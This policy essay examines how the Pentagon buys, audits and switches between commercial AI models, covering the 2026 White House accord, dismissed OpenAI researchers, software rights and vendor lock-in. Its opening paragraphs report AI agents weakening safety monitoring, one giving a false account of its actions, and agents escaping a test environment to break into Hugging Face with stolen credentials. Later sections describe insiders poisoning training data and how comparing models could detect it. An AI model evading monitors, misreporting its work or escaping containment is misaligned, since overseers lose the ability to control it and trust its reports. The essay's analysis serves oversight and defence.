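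Agents can also cause trouble that no employee intended. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents given routine instructions had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases, and that one agent later gave a false account of what it had done. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless persistence at a task but said it had no satisfying explanation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company had already revealed in July that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

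OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October OpenAI said its new monitors, when run on the records of the Hugging Face breach, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than catching an unexpected incident, because the engineers who built the monitors already had the breach to study.

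None of the published incidents involved a military model, but they suggest minimum safeguards for work on one. Each agent should have its own account, with fewer permissions than the engineer who directs it. No agent's account should be able to approve changes or alter the monitoring, and a person other than the engineer should approve any change to the monitoring.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which had become part of SpaceX in February. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

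1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it behaves, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees everyone else and receives their reports.

The arrangement resembles the controls in an accounts office, with a board to hear complaints. The accord created no new legal requirements, though its text leaves open later laws or regulations. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

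The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The promise for the board is softer. It "will aim" to have a committee meet by the same day to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

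The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they are meant to check. That may be useful if they help write the standards, though they would then be judging their own work. The committee could also end up reviewing compliance with standards only a few days old. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

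Each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Companies also do this for their financial accounts, where it works fairly well because the law requires the audit, a regulator inspects the auditors and shareholders can sue them. The accord has none of these safeguards. Under its four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board committee but not to the Pentagon.

The accord also concentrates on what models might do, such as hacking into systems in unintended ways, and it is less clear whether it covers what staff might do to a model. An auditor who interpreted it broadly could check this with little effort by comparing a sample of the changes a company made last year with their approvals. If one change in ten had skipped review, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If only one in a thousand had, the chance would be about 3 percent. Sampling can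 therefore expose a habit of skipping review, but it would probably miss an engineer who bypassed the rules once. To catch that, the auditor would need software that matches every installed change against an approval, and a complete change log that the company's engineers cannot edit.

The government is in an awkward position too. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and that Emil Michael is a vice chair. Michael knows enough to ask the companies hard questions about their auditors. But he also oversees the office that must meet the 30-day target for new models, and a critical audit would make that target harder to meet.

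### Employees who raise a concern

A close colleague may be the only person who could notice a well-hidden change to a model, so that colleague's willingness to speak up matters more than most of the controls above. Many people at OpenAI had reason to think about this in the fall of 2026.

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 8 the three published a letter to the company's safety committees denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that messages about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to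 investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job.

OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

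Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company with models on classified networks has good reason to control what information its employees share, and self-deleting messages leave no record for an auditor to check. But OpenAI has asked the public to accept its conclusion without seeing the evidence. The accord's outside auditors will also depend on employees speaking freely, and employees who saw a colleague lose his job over contact with an evaluator may say as little as possible.

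In an October 29 letter to Sam Altman, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked for answers by November 13 on what the three had shared and why it was a firing offense. The letter also raised an earlier warning, reported by The New York Times, that two employees had given executives months before the Hugging Face breach. They said OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The employees were free to object, but their warning changed nothing because the executives who heard it were the ones trying to ship quickly.

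Federal law gives some protection to employees of military contractors. Section 4701 of the military code forbids a contractor to punish a worker for reporting what the worker reasonably believes is gross mismanagement or waste on a Pentagon contract, a violation of law related to one, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The worker can report to:

- a member of Congress;
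- an inspector general or GAO;
- the Pentagon staff who oversee the contract;
- the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
- a court or grand jury;
- a manager at the company whose job is to deal with misconduct.

An employee who suffers reprisals can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, and the department can order the company to reinstate them with back pay.

Journalists and nonprofits such as METR are not on the list, so the law would probably not have protected the OpenAI researchers for anything they told outside groups, even about a Pentagon contract. An engineer at OpenAI or Google who found a poisoned training file would have a stronger claim to protection by going to the inspector general. But the company might argue that the 2025 prototype agreements don't count as contracts under the law, and an employee shouldn't have to settle that question before deciding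 whether to report the file. The law doesn't cover work for the intelligence agencies, but a separate statute covers contractors there.

The protection also does not require anyone to act on a report, as the handling of Tom Schiller's warning about Microsoft's escorts showed. An engineer who reported a corrupted model would need the report to reach someone who could read a training file.

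## What the government owns and whether it can change vendors

An official who rejects a vendor's new version of a model has to give users something else. If the only alternative is the old version, refusing gets harder as it ages, and the vendor knows this. An official's power to refuse therefore depends on what the Pentagon has the right to keep, whether a competitor could use it, and how long changing vendors would take.

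### Rights in software and models

Defense procurement rules settle most questions about software rights by asking who paid for the development. The current text took effect on February 1, 2026, through the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, which stands in for the regulation until officials revise it permanently. The contractor normally keeps ownership and gives the government a license. Suppose a contractor delivers a system for tracking convoys that has four parts:

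| Part of the system | Who paid to develop it | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Connector to the Army's databases | The government | Anything, including giving it to a competitor ("unlimited rights") |
| Map display | Both | Use and change it freely, and let other companies use it for government work; the limits usually end after five years ("government purpose rights") |
| Route planner, never sold to the public | The contractor | Run it on one computer at a time, back it up and modify it; share it with other contractors only for a few purposes, such as emergency repairs ("restricted rights") |
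| Commercial language model | The developer | Whatever the developer's license allows |

The last row probably covers most of the language models the Pentagon uses. Officials are supposed to buy commercial software under the license that the vendor customarily gives the public, unless that license conflicts with procurement law or doesn't meet users' needs. No standard clause adds further rights, so officials who want more have to negotiate, and they can't force a company to sell them. A customary license for a language model lets the customer send requests and use the answers, but it doesn't normally include the weights. When the subscription ends, the customer keeps its old answers but can no longer use the model.

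Congress chose this approach deliberately. The Industry Trade Associations (2026), four groups that backed Anthropic in its California case, trace it to a 1994 law that told agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable. The aim was to save time and avoid paying for research that companies had already done. With language models, the Pentagon got good products without paying to train them, but it has no claim on them as a funder.

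Officials may ask for information documenting the changes that a vendor made to commercial software at government expense. If the Pentagon pays for fine-tuning, it could try to use this rule to get a record of the examples and settings used, which it otherwise may never see. The developer would probably argue that "information" covers much less than that.

The other provision concerns delivery. The government can't use licensed software that it never receives, so the contract should list every item the contractor must deliver. If officials leave one out, a clause in many defense contracts lets them order software or data generated under the contract until three years after acceptance or termination.

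The 2025 prototype agreements fall outside these default rules, so the negotiated terms determine the developers' obligations. The Pentagon has published advice for its negotiators, including an August 2025 supplement on AI programs to its guidebook on intellectual property. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* calls the resulting strategies "conflicted". Officials want enough rights to maintain and upgrade an AI system for its whole life, which is in tension with their wish to attract companies that have never sold to the military.

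Rights in data may be more useful than rights in code. Evans and Conroy argue in *How Govt AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* that a government with rights in a training dataset could develop its own good model without seeing the source code of models trained on the same data. This is true of the 10,000 labeled patrol reports in the earlier example, which any developer could use to fine-tune its own model, but it is too optimistic for a model the size of Gemini, which no army could retrain.

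### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) has tried to put some of these rights into a standard clause. Its March 2026 draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, defined government data as everything staff put into an AI system and everything that came out, including logs and data derived from them. The government would also have owned any custom developments, and the clause would have overridden a vendor's commercial terms, according to *AI for GSA Contractors*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block.

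The March draft also gave the government a license to use the vendor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", wording close to the term Anthropic had refused. GSA dropped this license in June and added protection for material contractors had before the contract, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19. It is a deviation from GSA's regulations, so it works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, for which there is no date yet. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. These terms bear most directly on changing vendors:

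- Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its users actually have it.
- The contractor must report a material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers worse, within seven days of identifying it.
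- The government may suspend use at any time.
- At the end of the contract, the contractor must delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, unless officials direct otherwise in writing.

The first right requires only "reasonable efforts," which does not guarantee access, as Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. A contractor that resells another developer's model, as integrators often do, only has to pass on the developer's retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to get access to the successor. Zava gives the example of a commercial Claude model whose retirement Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026, with 61 days' notice. An office that needed two months to rebuild its software for the successor would have had no time left to test it.

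Under the reporting rule, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so users may already have the worse version by then. If the contractor hasn't noticed a change that one of its engineers made, it doesn't have to report it.

The deletion rule protects secrets, but it could make changing vendors harder. Someone has to remember to request the fine-tuned weights in writing before the contractor destroys them. Even then the government might not be able to use them, because a fine-tuned model contains the developer's whole original model. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that the clause's protected "Background Data" now includes intellectual property that existed before the contract. The developer would presumably claim that this covers its original weights. The file of training examples would be safer to request.

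The clause covers only some Pentagon purchases. Military offices can buy through GSA, and the Pentagon's rules on software rights exempt software bought from GSA's supply schedules. An Army office that gets a chatbot from a GSA schedule may therefore have a right to test the next version for 30 days, while another office working under a prototype agreement has only the rights the CDAO negotiated.

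### Public money and a private platform

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to use commercial AI to help find targets. Google was its main industry partner until 2018, when the company withdrew after thousands of employees protested. Palantir took over the contract, and the Maven Smart System became the project's most important product. Palantir owns this taxpayer-funded platform and, as Toh and Mullins note, licenses it to US allies as well as the US military. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have run inside it.

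Under the defense rules, a contractor can own software that the government paid for, because even full government funding normally buys only a license. The Pentagon's ability to change vendors depends on which license covers each part of the software. If Palantir wrote a component entirely at government expense under an ordinary defense contract, the Pentagon could give it to a competitor. If the component comes from Palantir's commercial products, the Pentagon probably has an ordinary commercial license. Officials are supposed to work this out for the smallest practicable piece of software, down to a single routine, which would be very laborious for a platform of Maven's size. A competitor that received only some of the pieces would still have to write the rest.

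The military can thus replace a model inside Maven much more easily than Maven itself. Toh and Mullins give a smaller example of the same problem in the Navy, which reportedly could not move a custom cloud off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it. Even if the government owns every satellite image and sensor reading in Maven, it may still need Palantir's software to understand how they are linked.

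### The move from Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic, after the dispute over contract terms, became an unplanned test of how fast it could change developers. On March 6, 2026, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2.

Before the order, Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* relayed Defense One's estimate that removal would take at least three months. Staff would have to:

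- change the way they fed data to the models;
- work out again how to share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely;
- check that the replacement models worked as the military expected.

Copying the new model's files onto a server is a small part of that work. According to Emil Michael, Palantir's engineers and the units had finished it for Maven months before September. On September 10, eight days after the deadline, he said the classified work as a whole was about 90 percent done and that he expected the rest to be finished by the end of the month. If that happened, the full move took about 208 days.

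Michael's figure is an official's estimate of his own project, and he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. What he counted could make a large difference, because the last tenth of the systems in a migration often includes old, unusual or important ones that people put off moving. In late October, Toh and Mullins were still unsure whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But much of their evidence that the move was difficult comes from press reports in March, when it had barely started.

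Contractors had a harder time than Michael implied. The Industry Trade Associations told the California court in June that members had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts and had spent months trying to interpret social media posts and shifting official statements. Some had built Claude into their products, while others had only used it to help make them, and it was unclear which of these uses they had to change. The associations wanted Anthropic to win, but the confusion they describe is easy to believe, because the government later conceded that Hegseth's first announcement went further than the law allowed.

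Users' accounts are mixed and cover different systems. Michael was talking about Maven when he said soldiers preferred the newer ChatGPT, while two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent were describing GenAI.mil, which never offered Claude. One had become so convinced of the portal's usefulness that staff had to run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. The other, the Claude subscriber who got more done at home, warned against overselling the department's progress and complained that the portal could not build agents or work inside an email inbox. That complaint is mostly about missing connections, so a better model on the same portal would probably not have fixed it.

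The test was also easier than the next one might be, because staff had half a year to work on a replacement while the sealed copies of Claude could still be used. OpenAI's classified models run only in the cloud, so if the Pentagon broke with OpenAI, it might have no old copy to use unless the unpublished terms provide for one.

### Keeping several developers ready

Michael regretted the reliance on one model mainly because of quality. The leading model changes every month or so, and if the only model had fallen behind its rivals, soldiers would have had a worse tool. An official told Vincent in August that the department wanted an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a vendor that is too hard to leave.

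Someone drafting a memo on GenAI.mil can switch among three models by choosing another from the menu. If engineers built an application around one model, the Pentagon can switch quickly only if somebody has already tested the application with another developer's model. Otherwise, the Pentagon still has several months of work ahead, even if it has signed an agreement with that developer.

An office can't afford to keep a spare model for every application, but it could sort applications by how long it could manage without each one. A tool that summarizes meeting notes can stay broken for a month, so it needs no spare. For an application that matches incoming missile warnings to units, the office should run a second model on real requests all the time, compare the answers, and practice the switch a few times a year. This takes extra computing and staff time to prepare for an event that may never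 happen.

### Interfaces that the government owns

An interface is the set of rules two pieces of software use to exchange messages. If the government owns the interface, any company can build to it, and no vendor can change it to shut out a rival. The Air Force is taking this approach with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside piloted fighters. It owns the specification for how the mission software communicates with the rest of the aircraft, so it can replace one company's mission software with another's without replacing the jet.

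The wider Pentagon favors the same idea. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* links the department's revised data manual to a strategy of "common components and standards" that would let companies compete to supply parts. The manual covers flexible agreements as well as ordinary contracts. The law firm also expects officials to push for broader license rights.

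Engineers can translate between two language model vendors' message formats in a few hours, because requests and answers are both text. But two models behind the same interface may respond differently to the same instruction. One model told to "flag urgent reports" may flag 40 a day, and its replacement 400. Such differences are harder to test for than errors in flight software. Engineers can test fairly clearly whether new flight software holds an altitude or obeys a no-fly boundary, but "urgent" depends on what the officers meant. A government-owned interface therefore makes it faster to change developers, but engineers still need to test the new model.

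Government ownership of the interface specifications would help most against dependence on an integrator. If the Pentagon owned the specification for how models, documents and user permissions connect in a system like Maven, another company could in principle offer a competing platform. If Palantir owns those connections, the Pentagon can change models and still depend on Palantir.

### A copy of the weights in escrow

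In an escrow arrangement, a neutral party holds something and releases it only if an agreed event occurs. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code, in case the maker goes bankrupt. A developer could likewise deposit the weights of each approved model, to be released if the company withdrew, failed or came under foreign control.

The deposit would have to include the weights, the software that runs the model, the filter and its settings, and the documentation. The Pentagon would also need enough suitable chips. A deposit that nobody has ever opened is likely to be missing something, and the best way to check is to ask engineers who don't work for the developer to start the model from it.

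Escrow would add little for a sealed deployment, in which the host already has the model files. The Pentagon might lack the right to keep using or fine-tuning them after the agreement ends, but it can buy that right through a contract clause. Escrow would matter much more for a vendor-operated service, though the escrowed copy would stop improving once the Pentagon and the vendor parted, giving the Pentagon perhaps a year to find a replacement. Developers would also resist, because each additional copy is another chance for someone to steal a model that was expensive to train.

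An inspector could also check the copy in use by comparing its digital fingerprint with that of a deposited copy. For this to work, the neutral party holding the deposit would have to receive the weights directly from the developer, not from the administrator under inspection.

### Compelling a developer

The government's last resort is the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. Amodei called that threat and the supply chain label "inherently contradictory", because one treated Claude as essential and the other as a danger. The two do fit together badly as legal findings, but officials could reasonably worry both that the military depended on Claude and that its supplier was unreliable, since an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when the military can't do without it.

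Hegseth used the label instead, so no court had to decide what the act allows. The act is best known for letting the government move its orders ahead of other customers' orders, which would help if computing time were short. Forcing a company to train a different product from the one it sells would go much further. Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor quoted in Security Management, thought a Cold War production law was the wrong way to choose the values in a military model. He argued that the threat would never have arisen if Congress had set limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, because Anthropic would have been more comfortable selling to the military.

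Forcing a developer to retrain a model also has a practical problem. Officials can check that files they ordered have arrived, but the Pentagon can't inspect retraining well, and the work depends on engineers who may think the order is wrong. Some would quit, and others might do the work badly, by accident or on purpose. An order to retrain Claude would have produced just the kind of new version that the government's lawyers feared Anthropic might poison. Compulsion makes sense for keeping an existing service running for a few months during a change of vendor, but it is a poor way to get a model that anyone would want to trust.

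### More vendors mean more people to check

Adding developers increases security risk. If 200 people at each developer can alter training files, using three developers exposes the Pentagon to 600 such people. The staff who test new versions, already stretched, would also have three times as many versions to examine. Any one of the 600 could corrupt their own company's model. The change would reach only part of the military, but that would not protect the units that use that model.

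The objection is correct if the Pentagon only keeps the models as alternatives, but it is weaker if the Pentagon uses them to check one another. The imaginary engineer, for example, trained a model to understate troop numbers at one port, a change that an acceptance test would probably miss. Software could send a random 5 percent of real questions to a second developer's model as well and compare the numbers in the answers. If analysts ask about the port 10 times a day, they will ask 70 such questions in a week, and the chance that the software duplicates none of them is 0.95 to the power of 70, or about 3 percent. To keep the change hidden, the engineer would then need an accomplice at the second company.

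The comparison would produce a lot of noise, because even models that are working properly often disagree. If half a million people ask five questions a day, the software would send 125,000 of those questions to both models. Even if only 2 percent of the pairs of answers gave different numbers, that would be 2,500 disagreements a day. Three or four disagreements about one port would be easy to miss unless the software grouped the results by place and looked for errors in the same direction. Both models would also have to run on the same network with access to the same reports. The models could also share errors. If their developers bought labels from the same firm or collected the same false web pages, both models could give the same wrong answer, and the software would record that as agreement.

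Comparing the two models' answers would not expose a change made by the integrator if both models receive the same standing instructions. If an engineer added an instruction to treat reports from a border crossing as routine, it would reach both models and their answers would match. The Pentagon could avoid this problem by having its own staff write the second model's instructions and run the comparison on machines that the integrator doesn't administer.
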